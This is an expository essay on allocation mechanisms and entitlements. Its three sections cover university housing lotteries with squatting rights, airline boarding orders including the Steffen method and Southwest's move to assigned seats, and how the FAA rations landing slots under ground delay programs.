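Universities that assign dormitory rooms have a related problem, but students cannot pay each other. Some students already have a room and may keep it, others are new, and graduates have left some rooms vacant. As of 2002, Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Michigan, Northwestern and Pennsylvania were among the universities using a lottery with "squatting rights". Existing tenants could keep their rooms or give them up and enter the lottery. Everyone in the lottery then chose from the available rooms in random order.

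This rule doesn't force anyone to give up a room, but it isn't individually rational for tenants who take part, because they can end up with a worse room. In *House allocation with existing tenants*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1999) argue that having to give up one room before getting another discourages tenants from moving, so large gains from trade may be lost.

An example from Sönmez, in *Housing Markets & House Allocation*, shows how. Student 1 lives in room A, and rooms B and C are vacant. Students 2 and 3 are newcomers. Each student's favourite room is worth 4 to them, the next 3 and the last 1:

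| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 (lives in A) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Newcomer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomer 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

If student 1 enters the lottery, there are six equally likely orders. Student 1 gets B in three of them, A in one, and C in the two where both newcomers choose first. The average value is (3 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1)/6 = 17/6, or about 2.83. Keeping A is worth 3, so student 1 stays out.

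Both newcomers now prefer B to C, and each gets B half the time. When newcomer 2 gets B, student 1 would rather have B than A, and newcomer 2 would gladly trade. Swapping would make both better off, but the lottery provides no way to swap. The outcome is therefore not Pareto efficient, although everyone respected student 1's right to keep A.

Michigan's housing office ran a restricted market for leases after the main assignment. Returning students could pass a lease to a newly entering student but could not trade with each other. Chen and Sönmez, whose experiments come up below, regard this market as some evidence that worthwhile moves were still possible after the lottery.

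### You request my house, I get your turn

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's remedy is to let tenants ask for a better room without giving up the old one first. One version of their procedure has the name "you request my house, I get your turn", and it works as follows:

1. Put everyone in an order, for instance by lottery, and let each person in turn choose their favourite remaining room.
2. If someone asks for a room whose tenant has not yet chosen, move that tenant to the front of the line, directly ahead of the person who asked.
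3. If the requests form a loop, in which each tenant wants the next one's room, give all of them what they want and carry on.

If the order is 2-1-3, newcomer 2 asks for A, so student 1 moves to the front and chooses B. Newcomer 2 then gets A, and newcomer 3 gets C. The swap that did not happen under the lottery now happens, and the total value is 9, the highest possible.

In the order 3-2-1, newcomer 3 takes B, which nobody holds. Newcomer 2 asks for A, and student 1 again moves to the front. B is taken, so student 1 keeps A and newcomer 2 takes C. Under the lottery, this order would have left student 1 with C.

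The procedure is individually rational for tenants because nobody can take a tenant's room before the tenant has had a turn, and the tenant can always ask for their own room. It is Pareto efficient because each person, whether alone or in a loop, gets their favourite of the remaining rooms, so giving anyone a better room would mean taking it from someone who chose earlier. It is also strategy-proof because a false list of preferences cannot undo choices that others have already made, and a true list gets a person the best room still available.

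In *House allocation with existing tenants: A characterization*, Sönmez and Unver (2010) proved that only procedures of this type are Pareto efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof while also meeting two technical requirements. The first is, roughly, that the labels on the vacant rooms should not affect the result. The second is that if some students leave with their assigned rooms and the procedure runs again, the remaining students should get the same rooms as before.

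### Who pays for the guarantee

In Sönmez's example the effect on everyone can be calculated by going through all the possible orders. The following table gives the average value of each student's room:

| Arrangement | Student 1 | Newcomer 2 | Newcomer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, student 1 stays out | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| Lottery, student 1 has to enter | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 8.67 |
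| "You request my house", all three in random order | 3.67 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 8.50 |
| "You request my house", newcomers first | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 8.50 |

A coordinator who could force student 1 into the lottery would get the highest average total, 8.67. With the guarantee, the average is 8.5, about 2 percent lower. But without the guarantee, student 1 can stay out of the lottery and would do so, which would reduce the average to 7.5, a full point lower than with the guarantee.

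The guarantee protects only tenants. When all three students choose in random order, newcomer 3's average falls from 2.5 to 2.33, because student 1 now competes for B instead of staying in A. If the newcomers choose first, nobody does worse on average than under the lottery that student 1 avoids. So the order matters a good deal, and a university could easily choose one without realizing that it affects whether newcomers end up worse off.

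A natural way to set up an exchange of student rooms is to give each newcomer a random vacant room and then let everybody trade. In *House Allocation with Existing Tenants: An Equivalence*, Sönmez and Ünver proved that this amounts to putting all the newcomers ahead of all the existing tenants. It removes the tenants' claim to the vacant rooms. Sönmez and Ünver call this an extreme bias towards newcomers, since most universities mean to favour existing tenants. They concede that someone could defend it as fair, because tenants already have a room to fall back on.

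The procedure also conflicts with the norm of waiting one's turn. In the order 2-3-1, newcomer 3 is ahead of student 1. But when newcomer 2 asks for A, student 1 moves to the front and takes B, which leaves newcomer 3 with C. Newcomer 3 wanted B and had a better lottery number than student 1. Someone who thinks a lottery number confers a claim could feel as wronged as a person in line at Grand Central Station when someone cuts in.

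A dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has used a different rule since the 1980s. Guillen and Kesten (2012), in *Matching Markets with Mixed Ownership*, showed that it is equivalent to a version of the Gale–Shapley procedure, a method for matching people with places. The rule lets tenants keep their rooms but otherwise never lets anyone overtake a person with a better number. In the order 2-3-1, it would leave student 1 in A and give B to newcomer 2, although each would prefer the other's room. The rule forbids a swap because student 1 would get B ahead of newcomer 3, who has a better number. A coordinator therefore cannot always honour both the tenant's claim and the place in line and still reach a Pareto-efficient result.

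### What tenants did in the laboratory

In *Improving Efficiency of On-Campus Housing*, Chen and Sönmez (2002) tested the lottery against "you request my house, I get your turn" with 480 undergraduates at Michigan. In the basic version, eight tenants and four newcomers competed for 12 rooms, each worth between $1 and $15 to the student who got it. The tenants' own rooms ranged from their second choice to their seventh. Each student played once and knew only their own payoffs. Under both rules, tenants could opt out and keep their rooms, but under the second rule they could not gain by doing so.

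Under the lottery, 46.9 percent of tenants took part, compared with 78.8 percent under the new rule. In the basic version, the lottery achieved about 75 percent of the earnings possible in a Pareto-efficient allocation, and the new rule achieved about 89 percent. The figures were similar with 60 students in a session. With randomly generated payoffs, the gap was smaller. The lottery achieved 88 percent and the new rule 93 percent.

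Tenants with good rooms were the most reluctant to take part. Everyone whose room was worth $10 or more stayed out of the lottery. Under the new rule, 49 percent of tenants with rooms worth at least $12 also stayed out, even though they had nothing to lose by taking part. Chen and Sönmez suggest that some were content with their rooms and didn't bother to work through the instructions, while others misunderstood them. About 71 percent of participants ranked the rooms truthfully under the new rule and 74 percent under the lottery, though both rules are strategy-proof for those who take part.

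The simulations suggest that the new rule would be fully efficient if everyone understood it, but that teaching people to rank rooms honestly would improve the lottery by at most 3.6 percent. Most of the lottery's efficiency loss comes from tenants who have good reason to stay out of it.

A smaller experiment isolates the fear of losing a room. In *An experimental study of house allocation mechanisms* (Chen and Sönmez, 2004), one tenant and two newcomers competed for two rooms, and everyone knew everyone's payoffs. The tenant's own room paid the tenant $10, the vacant one $15, and having no room $3. Entering the lottery was worth about $10.17 on average, slightly more than keeping the room, yet only a third of the tenants entered. When tenants could opt out of a version of the new rule, all of them took part. Every session under the new rule was fully efficient, while four of the nine lottery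 sessions reached only 61 percent efficiency.

Loss aversion could explain this. A tenant who entered the lottery had a one in two chance of gaining $5 and a one in three chance of losing $7. If losses count twice as much as gains, the gamble is worth 2.50 − 4.67 = −2.17, so staying out is better. Ordinary dislike of risk would also explain it, and only nine tenants faced the lottery, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

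Later experiments give weaker support for the guarantee. Guillen and Kesten found that significantly more people took part under the MIT rule than under the new one, although both let tenants keep their rooms. Carrillo and Singhal (2014), in *Tiered housing allocation with pre-announced rankings*, report the rates as 78 and 48 percent. In their own experiment, only about 40 percent took part, whether the rule was the lottery, the new procedure or the Gale–Shapley version. The guarantee didn't attract more participants, so the lottery was the most efficient of the three.

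Carrillo and Singhal had made two important changes. They divided people into four ranks, and a person of higher rank could take a room from a tenant of lower rank, so the guarantee held only within ranks. They also told people their place in the order before people chose whether to take part. Those near the back tended to stay out, apparently because they thought they had little chance of a better room. Six rounds of practice did not change this, and rank had little effect. Carrillo and Singhal suspect the announcement explains at least some of the difference from earlier results, but they did not run the experiment without it.

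Tenants therefore have to understand the guarantee before it can help them. The new rule already protected their entitlement, so those who stayed out were not defending it against the coordinator. A housing office could avoid part of the problem by entering every tenant automatically and treating a blank form as a request to keep their current room. It could also keep the order secret until everyone had submitted a list.

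### When strong entitlements cost efficiency and when they add to it

The difference between queues and rooms comes partly from what people want. Everyone in a line prefers an earlier place, so without money no two people can trade places and both gain. Students disagree about which rooms are best, so a guarantee can do no harm and still leave many trades open. If all students ranked the rooms the same way, the rooms would be like places in a queue. Gershkov and Schweinzer's results would apply, and tenants would have to be paid to move.

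The two cases also use different standards. Gershkov and Schweinzer require the largest total benefit, whereas the room procedure guarantees only Pareto efficiency. With the order 3-2-1, the procedure produces a total of 8, although moving student 1 to C and newcomer 2 to A would raise it to 9. Without compensation, student 1 would have no reason to agree to the move.

A strong entitlement therefore reduces efficiency most when everyone wants what its holder has and nobody else knows what price the holder would accept. Even then the loss can be moderate, as the 16 percent in the two-person line suggests, though that figure would change with the number of people and the spread of their waiting costs. A guarantee that people can keep what they have is most likely to raise efficiency when they can refuse to take part, hold things that others value more than they do, and would otherwise stay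 away mainly because they might end up with less. In that situation, a coordinator who requires people to give up what they have first will get fewer participants and fewer trades.

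## Airline boarding: the fastest method no airline uses

A student who enters a housing lottery can end up with a worse room. An airline passenger with an assigned seat risks much less by giving up a place in the boarding line, because the seat stays the same and the plane leaves no later. The passenger mainly risks losing nearby overhead bin space, so the boarding line should be easy to reorder. A computer search found a very fast order in 2008, but no airline uses it. Passengers' sense of entitlement is only one possible reason, and some others have better evidence.

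### How luggage blocks the aisle

Most of the delay comes from passengers stopping in the aisle to lift their bags into the bins, because on a plane with one aisle nobody can get past them. *Optimal boarding method for airline passengers* (Steffen, 2008) explains why boarding from the back doesn't help. If the 12 passengers in the last two rows board first, they form a line about 12 rows long. Only the first few can reach their rows and put their bags away, while the others wait in the aisle and hold up everyone behind them.

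Steffen simulated a full plane with 20 rows of six seats to find a better boarding order. Each passenger needed some free space in front or behind to stow a bag, which took a random number of time steps, up to 100. The program started with one boarding order, swapped two passengers at random, and kept the swap if the plane boarded at least as fast. After about 10,000 rounds, people next to each other in line tended to have seats about two rows apart.

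Steffen extended this pattern into a complete order. On a plane with 12 rows, it works as follows:

1. The passengers in window seats 12F, 10F, 8F, 6F, 4F and 2F enter in that order. Each has room to stow a bag when they reach their row.
2. The passengers in the opposite window seats of the same rows follow, and then those in the window seats of the odd-numbered rows, one side at a time.
3. The middle seats fill in the same pattern, and then the aisle seats.

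Six people can stow their bags at once, and nobody has to stand up to let a neighbour in.

### How much time it saves

*Experimental test of airplane boarding methods* (Steffen and Hotchkiss, 2011) tested the order on people. In the experiment, 72 volunteers and Hollywood extras, most with luggage, boarded a 12-row mock cabin using five methods. The table shows the boarding times next to the averages from 100 runs of the 2008 simulation.

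| Boarding order | Simulation, 120 passengers (time steps) | Test, 72 passengers (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Steffen order | 1,312 | 3:36 |
| Every second row, one side at a time | 2,670 | – |
| Window, then middle, then aisle seats | 2,750 | 4:13 |
| Random order with assigned seats | 2,846 | 4:44 |
| Blocks of rows | 4,727 | 6:54 |
| Back to front in strict order | 6,276 | 6:11 |
| Front to back in strict order | 6,373 | – |

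The Steffen order was fastest both times, but by a much smaller margin with real people. One reason is that each batch of passengers has to wait near the door for the previous batch and then walk the length of the cabin.

Steffen and Hotchkiss ran each method only once and put the uncertainty in each time at about 10 percent. The Steffen order beat the window-middle-aisle order by 37 seconds, barely more than the margin of error in that difference, about 33 seconds. It beat block boarding by more than three minutes, which is far too much to be chance. But an airline that boards in blocks could get 81 percent of that saving by switching to the window-middle-aisle order, or 66 percent by letting people with assigned seats board in any order, which takes no organising.

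### Why airlines might not want it

These figures suggest that airlines don't use the Steffen order because the last minute saved isn't worth much. Steffen and Hotchkiss cite a 2008 estimate that each minute at the terminal costs an airline about $30. If boarding a plane of twice the length takes twice the time, the Steffen order would save about $198 per flight compared with blocks, but only $37 compared with the window-middle-aisle order. They concede that airlines may not save the full amount, because maintenance and restocking also take time.

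Greg Forbes, who manages the airport experience at Delta Air Lines, doubts that the saving would last in practice. In MPR News' *Southwest is changing how it boards planes* (2024), he says that elaborate plans would probably gain a minute or two, but that the airline would lose it again as soon as someone struggled with a bag or went back for their headphones. Forbes offers no measurements, but his estimate presumably draws on Delta's daily experience of boarding planes.

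Lining people up in an exact order is also difficult. *Analysis of Parallel Boarding Methods in a Multi-Aisle Flying Wing Aircraft* (2024) accepts that the Steffen order is the fastest under its assumptions but calls it infeasible in practice. Steffen and Hotchkiss found it fairly easy to line passengers up in their test, although those passengers had agreed to take part. They also note that Southwest Airlines already had customers line up in a set order.

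In the simulation, putting 10 percent of passengers in the wrong places added about 20 percent to the boarding time. Even with 60 percent out of place, boarding took 2,311 steps, which was still faster than random boarding. But these mistakes were simple swaps, and the simulation did not include people who turned up late, so it only partly addresses Forbes's point.

Separating families is a weaker objection. The Steffen order would send a child in a window seat aboard well before a parent in the aisle seat, which few parents would accept, but an airline can make exceptions. In the 72-passenger test, three pairs of parents and children boarded first under every method, and the Steffen order was still the fastest. Boarding every second row, one side at a time, would let people who sit side by side board together. In the simulation, this was about as fast as the window-middle-aisle order.

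The Steffen order treats passengers who expect to board first badly, because the last person aboard has an aisle seat near the front, where many of an airline's best customers like to sit. Berg notes in *What Southwest's Move to Assigned Seating Says About the Realities* that elite travellers expect to go first, but also describes priority boarding, seat selection and premium cabins as major sources of profit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an airline is protecting its revenue or respecting its customers' claims, since either motive would lead it to let the same people board first.

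Revenue alone could explain why airlines don't use the Steffen order. The $198 saving is about $1.38 for each of the 144 passengers. An airline that earns more than that per passenger from selling early boarding would lose money if it had to give up those sales to adopt the Steffen order, even if no passenger felt wronged. The cost of a minute has presumably risen since 2008, so the threshold is probably higher now.

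Another weakness of the entitlement explanation is that an airline could let its priority customers board first and put everyone else in the Steffen order. If status were the only obstacle, some airline would probably have done so. There is better evidence that airlines avoid the method because it saves little time over simpler ones and because they earn money from selling priority, though most of the evidence for any of these motives is what people in the industry say.

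### United's compromise and Southwest's change of mind

United Airlines has adopted part of the idea. According to MPR News, it boards window seats first, then middle, then aisle, but still lets customers with higher status board before everyone else. Some of those customers have aisle or middle seats and must get up when their neighbours arrive, which slows boarding. United accepts this delay and lets its frequent flyers keep their priority.

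For about fifty years, Southwest let passengers choose any free seat once they were on board. According to Fortune (2026), the airline started doing this to fill planes quickly and fit more flights into the day. Passengers who checked in late boarded late and often had only middle seats to choose from. Over time, Southwest also began selling places near the front of the line.

In 2006, Southwest tested the window-middle-aisle order with real passengers in San Diego. Doug Lawson, who worked on the project, told MPR News that it was about 20 percent faster than open seating. Southwest kept open seating because its leaders feared that a change would damage the brand. This may be the clearest sign of entitlement in the case, though it involved ordinary customers used to picking their own seats, not an elite.

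By 2024 the company had changed its view. Its chief executive, Bob Jordan, said 80 percent of customers wanted an assigned seat and that the lack of one was the main reason people left for a competitor. Open seating also depended on passengers' cooperation, and some longtime customers complained that others boarded early and saved seats.

There was also an operational argument. Jordan told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *How Bob Jordan charted a new course for Southwest Airlines*, that open seating had been fast when planes were 55 to 60 percent full but had become slower as they approached 90 percent. Lawson's account suggests that this is because people avoid the middle seats on a half-empty plane, so hardly anyone has to get up for a neighbour. As the plane fills, more people have to take middle seats, and more of their neighbours have to get up to let them in.

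On January 27, 2026, Southwest introduced assigned seats and eight boarding groups. A passenger's group depends on their seat or fare, their frequent-flyer status and whether they hold the airline's credit card (One Mile at a Time, *Southwest Airlines Now Has Eight Boarding Groups, Ends "Cattle Call"*). Southwest adopted much the same ranking as its competitors, rather than the order it tested in 2006.

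### What happened after the switch

Jordan said that all of the company's modelling showed faster boarding with assigned seats. This was a forecast, and there appear to be no published measurements to check it against.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Deep Arrival's *Southwest Crews Report Five Minutes Earlier From August 1* (2026), which draws on reporting by Simple Flying, says Southwest told cabin crews to arrive 35 minutes before departure instead of 30 on most domestic flights with two of its 737 models. Specialists linked the change to slower stowing of bags. Southwest said that boarding times had not changed and still ranged from 30 to 45 minutes. It had also started charging for checked bags in 2025, which gave people a reason to bring more luggage into the cabin, so slower boarding, if it happened, could have had little to do with the seats.

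Two weeks after the switch, CBS News reported in *Southwest says it has "some kinks we are trying to work out"* that loyalty members and people who had paid for extra legroom were finding the bins above their seats full. A passenger in row four said there was no bin space before row 20. Another, who had refused to pay to choose seats, complained that the system had put a two-year-old in a row with no family members. According to Audacy (2026), some of the airline's top-tier frequent flyers also objected that they could no longer easily change seats on board.

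Southwest responded mostly by giving its best customers more protection for their bin space. It moved the crew's bin to the back of the plane to free up space at the front. About a month after the switch, The Points Guy reported that Southwest would put up signs reserving the bins above the extra-legroom seats for the passengers sitting there. The airline also planned to balance the boarding groups better and install larger bins faster. Tony Roach, Southwest's chief customer officer, said most of the people the airline had heard from found boarding calmer and smoother.

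Southwest gave its frequent flyers further priority in spring 2026. It told members of A-List, a frequent-flyer tier, that they would all board in Group 1 from April 30, according to an email posted by a forum user (Blitzjb, 2026, *A-List Preferred Will Board Before G1 Starting 4/30/26*). The thread's title indicates that the higher tier, A-List Preferred, would now board before Group 1.

Staff also had claims. The flight attendants' union, TWU Local 556, told its members that boarding could begin only after they had finished their pre-flight duties, whatever the time. It also insisted that Southwest respect existing agreements and work with the union before making operational changes. A coordinator designed only around passengers can overlook these entitlements, even though a faster boarding order also depends on the crew's cooperation.

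Customers kept complaining. In July, WBAP's *'The New Spirit Airlines'* (2026) covered a viral post that compared Southwest unfavourably to the budget carrier Spirit, and in late November Barton (2026) listed more complaints in *9 Common Traveler Complaints About Southwest Airlines*. But the business did well. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports that about 60 percent of customers bought something better than the basic product in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 20 percent in 2025. Jordan said the airline was attracting new customers and keeping existing ones. Southwest Airlines (2026) then announced record revenue for the third quarter.

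These results suggest that, despite the complaints, too few customers left to hurt Southwest. They don't show that customers liked the new boarding process, since the airline changed its bag fees, loyalty programme and seats at around the same time.

### Does visible privilege make passengers angrier?

Selling priority could do harm that revenue figures don't measure. DeCelles and Norton (2016), in *Physical and situational inequality on airplanes predicts air rage*, studied between one and five million flights by a large international airline around 2010, along with its records of abusive or unruly passengers. Economy class had 1.58 incidents per 1,000 flights on planes with a first-class cabin and 0.14 on planes without one.

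Planes with first class may differ in other ways, so DeCelles and Norton controlled for legroom, delays, distance, number of seats and several other factors. With these controls, the odds of an incident in economy were 3.84 times as high when first class was present. Among planes with first class, they compared boarding at the front, which takes economy passengers past the first-class seats, with boarding in the middle. Front boarding was associated with 2.18 times the odds of an incident in economy and 11.86 times the odds in first class. The last figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 84.

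Crede, Gelman and Nickerson, in *Questionable association between front boarding and air rage*, noticed that before any controls, the odds of an incident in economy were about a fifth as high on planes with front boarding as on other planes. The association became positive only after DeCelles and Norton added their controls. Crede and colleagues argue that researchers should generally treat such a reversal as a statistical artefact unless they have a strong theoretical explanation.

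A reversal can be genuine. If the planes that board in the middle are larger and fly further, they will have more incidents because more people spend more time on them, and a good analysis should correct for that. *Kicks in a plane* (2020), a post on the blog Just the Social Facts, suggests that this correction went wrong. If each passenger has the same small chance of causing trouble on every mile, the probability of an incident is roughly proportional to passengers times distance. The statistical model used the logarithm of the odds but entered seats and distance without taking their logarithms, so it would predict too few incidents on medium-sized planes. If those are the planes with both a first-class cabin and front boarding, an effect of size would appear in the model as an effect of the cabin and the door.

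Outsiders can't easily check this because a confidentiality agreement prevents DeCelles and Norton from sharing the data. They defended their results against another critic in *Relationships between inequality and air rage are robust to additional specifications*, and in their answer to Crede and colleagues they argued that such reversals can be meaningful. Gelman (2017), in *air rage update*, replied that the data seemed to be of low quality and that the model left out potentially important interactions, such as with alcohol. The study is too weak to support the claim that priority boarding causes air rage. Even if its results were right, they would concern the sight of first class, not the order of boarding.

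### Claims that a company creates and sells

People in an ordinary line have claims against one another, but a passenger who pays for extra legroom has a claim against the airline, which set the terms and took the money. Within two weeks, Southwest customers who bought the new seats felt strongly entitled to the bins above them and were angry to find other people's bags there, although nobody had had their own bin under open seating. Southwest then made their expectation a rule. But reserving a bin for one passenger leaves less space for the rest, which may give them a reason to complain.

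Priority also becomes less valuable as more people get it. Once every A-List member boards in Group 1, members of the higher tier gain little from being in that group, and the airline needs to board them before it. Each new priority level makes it harder to introduce a faster boarding order later, because more people stand to lose something they paid for or earned.

An airline that wanted to switch could compensate these customers, or stop offering priority boarding and let existing claims run out. The photocopying-shop survey suggests that the second option would provoke less anger, since new customers would never have had the privilege. But the airline has little reason to try while it makes money from the ranking. Compensating the holidaymaker in the bakery would take 50 cents, but an airline would also have to replace its own income from selling places.

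Southwest ended open seating after half a century and says it kept its customers. Yet within weeks it acted to protect people who had bought the seats it had just begun to sell. At least at this company, the revenue from an entitlement seems to have mattered more than how long customers had held it.

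## Landing slots in bad weather: a scheme airlines accepted

When fog or a storm reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, decides which flight lands when. Its old method filled every landing slot in theory, but airlines undermined it by withholding information. Since 1998 the FAA has used rules that treat a slot as belonging to the airline whose flight was due to land then. Airlines have accepted these rules, even though a computer regularly moves their flights into one another's slots.

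### How a ground delay program works

Before 1981, flights to a congested airport took off and circled until they could land. Now the FAA announces a ground delay program, usually hours ahead. As Jensen (1999) explains in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, the FAA first decides how many flights an hour the airport can accept. It then gives each flight an arrival time and subtracts the flying time to find when the plane should leave. The plane waits on the ground until then, which saves fuel and reduces crowding in the airspace around the destination.

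These programs are routine at some airports. San Francisco had one on 96 days in the first nine months of 1998. Airlines scheduled an average of more than 45 arrivals there between 10:00 and 11:00 a.m., but the programs typically allowed about 30.

### Why airlines withheld information

The older rule, Grover-Jack, ranked flights by the most recent arrival estimates their airlines had reported. Suppose an airport can land one plane every four minutes, at 10:00, 10:04, 10:08 and 10:12. Flights B, A, C and D belong to different airlines and are scheduled for 10:00, 10:01, 10:02 and 10:06. Flight A has a mechanical problem, and its airline reports that it can't land before 10:07.

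Flight A now has the latest estimated time of the four, so the old rule puts it last, at 10:12. The fault had already delayed A by six minutes, and the ranking adds another five. Airlines called this the "double penalty". *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) quotes the FAA's acknowledgment that airlines didn't send in information that would clearly cost them money.

Airlines had the most reason not to report a repair when it could overlap with the wait. If a flight needed an hour of repairs and faced 90 minutes on the ground anyway, its airline lost nothing by keeping quiet, whereas a report could push the flight further back. Airlines also had a reason to hide cancellations. A cancelled flight had no estimated arrival time, so an airline that reported the cancellation early got no slot for it, while one that kept quiet could use the slot for another of its planes.

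If an airline had no other plane ready, the slot went unused, according to Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012). In the example, that would leave the 10:04 slot empty. If A then landed at 10:16, the four flights would be 27 minutes late in total, compared with 15 minutes if every slot from 10:00 to 10:12 were used.

Airlines had grievances besides money. *Dynamic Slot Exchange Mechanisms in Air Traffic Management* (Ball and Vossen, 2004) reports that they felt the old system treated them unfairly and feared that their information would help competitors. They could not leave the system, because no airline can set up its own landing schedule. Instead, they withheld information the FAA needed.

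### Ration-by-schedule and Compression

The new rules start with ration-by-schedule, which takes flights in the order of their original schedule and gives each one the earliest slot left. B gets 10:00, A gets 10:04, C gets 10:08 and D gets 10:12. A's mechanical problem doesn't affect this allocation. A's airline owns the 10:04 slot and may use it for another of its flights.

If no flight from that airline can use the slot, a program called Compression fills the gap:

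1. It takes the earliest empty slot and looks for a later flight of the same airline that could use it. If there is one, that flight moves up.
2. Otherwise, the earliest later flight of any airline that could use the slot moves up, and the slot's owner receives the one that flight has left.
3. The program repeats the search for the slot that has just become empty, and continues until no flight can use any of the gaps.

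C can land at 10:04, so it moves up from 10:08. A's airline receives the 10:08 slot in exchange and uses it for A, which can land from 10:07.

| Flight | Scheduled | Can land from | Old rule | Ration-by-schedule | After Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| A | 10:01 | 10:07 | 10:12 | 10:04 (too early) | 10:08 |
| C | 10:02 | 10:02 | 10:04 | 10:08 | 10:04 |
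| D | 10:06 | 10:06 | 10:08 | 10:12 | 10:12 |

Total delay is 15 minutes both under the old rule and after Compression, so the new rules save no time here if everyone is honest. They move four minutes of delay from A to D. The gain comes from honouring the airline's claim to 10:04, because A's airline then has no reason to hide the problem and waste the slot. When it reports the problem, someone else can use the slot.

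D lands four minutes later than it would have under the old rule, and its airline could complain. But D was scheduled last, and it keeps the slot that the schedule order gave it. If the airlines take that order as the baseline, C gains and nobody loses. In the condition for complying, v is then never less than r, so the felt loss is zero.

Jensen gives a larger example with 11 flights from three airlines and one landing every ten minutes. Ration-by-schedule produces 320 minutes of delay. One airline then cancels a flight and moves two others up, which cuts the total to 260 minutes but leaves a slot that the airline can't use. Compression moves four flights up by one slot each, which saves another 40 minutes and cuts the total to 220. The airline that cancelled saves 10 of those 40 minutes, and its competitors save the other 30.

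There is also a mathematical argument for the schedule order. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman point out in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* that this order makes the longest delay as short as possible, then the next longest, and so on. Reducing one flight's delay would require giving another flight a delay at least as long.

However, the FAA does not apply the order to planes already in the air or coming from far away, so the remaining flights absorb more of the delay. In programs at Boston's Logan airport in early 2001, these exemptions added about 11 minutes of delay per flight for US Airways and about 18 for another carrier. Ball and colleagues showed that optimisation could reduce the added delays to 2 and 5 minutes by keeping each airline as close as possible to the entitlement it had under the schedule order.

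### What changed in 1998

According to Ball (2001), in *Improving System Performance Through Collaborative Decision Making (CDM)*, the new rules grew out of data-sharing experiments between the FAA and airlines in 1993. Airlines, the FAA and several research groups took part in the project. The prototype began at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. The FAA extended it to LaGuardia and St. Louis in April and to all major US airports in September.

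A new network sent airlines an updated list of flights every five minutes. Airlines could also use the same software as the FAA to preview how a change would affect the schedule. Ball and Vossen say the new rules led airlines to supply up-to-date information about their plans, and that this was essential to the improved communication. Ball's group worked on the project, so this is an insider's judgement, but the rules clearly removed one reason for airlines to withhold this information.

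Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that improvements of this kind saved $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999. That was probably around 1 percent of the cost of weather delays, though the figures come from different years. A 2008 Senate report put the cost of all US flight delays at more than $40 billion a year, and weather causes roughly a fifth of delays, which would be about $8 billion. Much of the remaining cost is unavoidable because fog limits how many planes an airport can land, however the slots are assigned.

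It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from respecting the airlines' claims. *Enhancements to the FAA Ground-Delay Program Under Collaborative Decision Making* lists real-time data exchange, new slot algorithms and new software, all introduced together. Better software might have saved some of the money even under the old ranking.

Thomas Vossen and Michael Ball, whom Schummer and Vohra quote, wrote that airlines generally agreed this was a fair way to ration slots. Self-interest could also explain this agreement, since every airline has some flights with problems and gains from the new rules when it does. Airlines also meet in the same queue year after year, and Allon and Hanany's theory predicts that people in that situation will tolerate efficient exceptions. The case shows that entitlements and efficiency can support each other, but it is weaker evidence of how much airlines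 resent a violation for its own sake.

Kellogg Insight explains that the slots legally belong to the federal government, but the airlines claim something like squatters' rights because they have invested in staff and schedules around those times.

### A property right that Compression does not protect

Schummer and Vohra asked whether Compression does what its designers intended. They first proved that an airline can't gain by lying about when a flight could land. Reporting too late a time either leaves the flight in the slot it would have had anyway or gets it a later one. Reporting too early a time either changes nothing or gets the flight a slot it can't use.

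They then tested a strong form of property right. Airlines may rearrange their own flights and trade slots with one another, so no group of them should be able to do better by trading only among themselves. Economists call an outcome that passes this test a core outcome. Compression can fail it, as in this example with five slots:

| Slot | At the start | Compression | Trade between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
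| 1 | Empty, owned by A | C's flight | B's flight |
| 2 | Empty, owned by B | B's flight | A's flight |
| 3 | C's flight | A's flight | C's flight |
| 4 | B's flight | Empty | Empty |
| 5 | A's flight | Empty | Empty |

A's flight can't land before slot 2, while the other two could land in slot 1. Compression gives slot 1 to C because C's flight is the next in line that can use it. But A and B could have swapped their empty slots. Both would then have landed earlier, and C would have stayed in slot 3.

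Both outcomes fill the first three slots, so total delay is the same. Both are also individually rational. A's complaint would be that Compression assigned it a bad trading partner without letting it choose.

Schummer and Vohra's alternative, TradeCycle, is related to the procedure for student rooms. Each flight points to the earliest slot it can use. An occupied slot points to the flight in it. An empty slot points to its owner's earliest remaining flight or, if the owner has none left, to the earliest remaining flight of any airline. Whenever the arrows form a loop, each flight in the loop gets the slot it points to. In the example, B's flight points to A's empty slot 1, which points to A's flight, which points to B's empty slot 2, which points back to B's flight, so A and B make the trade they want. TradeCycle always produces a core outcome, and airlines still can't gain by lying about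 when their flights could land.

Airlines could in theory get the same result by trading slots themselves. The FAA lets them propose swaps during a program, but Schummer and Vohra call this procedure unwieldy because it requires another airline to be looking for trades at the same time. In Kellogg Insight, Vohra doubts that airlines have enough time to form trading groups. The violation may therefore cause little trouble in practice, and an airline may not notice it unless it works out what it could have got from a different partner.

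### The remaining reason to hide an empty slot

Under both Compression and TradeCycle, an airline can sometimes gain by pretending that an empty slot is full. US Department of Transportation officials raised this concern in a 1996 memo, asking whether the system could detect airlines holding slots they didn't plan to use, and whether it should take those slots away.

Schummer and Vohra give an example with seven slots, in which airline A owns two empty ones, slots 1 and 3. If A reports both as empty, Compression trades slot 1 for a slot too late for A to use, and A's only flight ends up in slot 5. If A instead reports a made-up flight in slot 1, the trades happen in a different order and its real flight gets slot 4. Its competitors' three flights then each land one slot later than if A had reported truthfully.

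Schummer told Kellogg Insight that he considered it unlikely that an airline would hide a slot in practice. The airline would have to calculate in advance that doing so would help, while other airlines were changing their own plans, and the FAA would eventually notice that the supposed flight had never taken off. He and Vohra call for research on how often the opportunity arises, since their examples show only that it can arise.

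### Why full efficiency encourages lying

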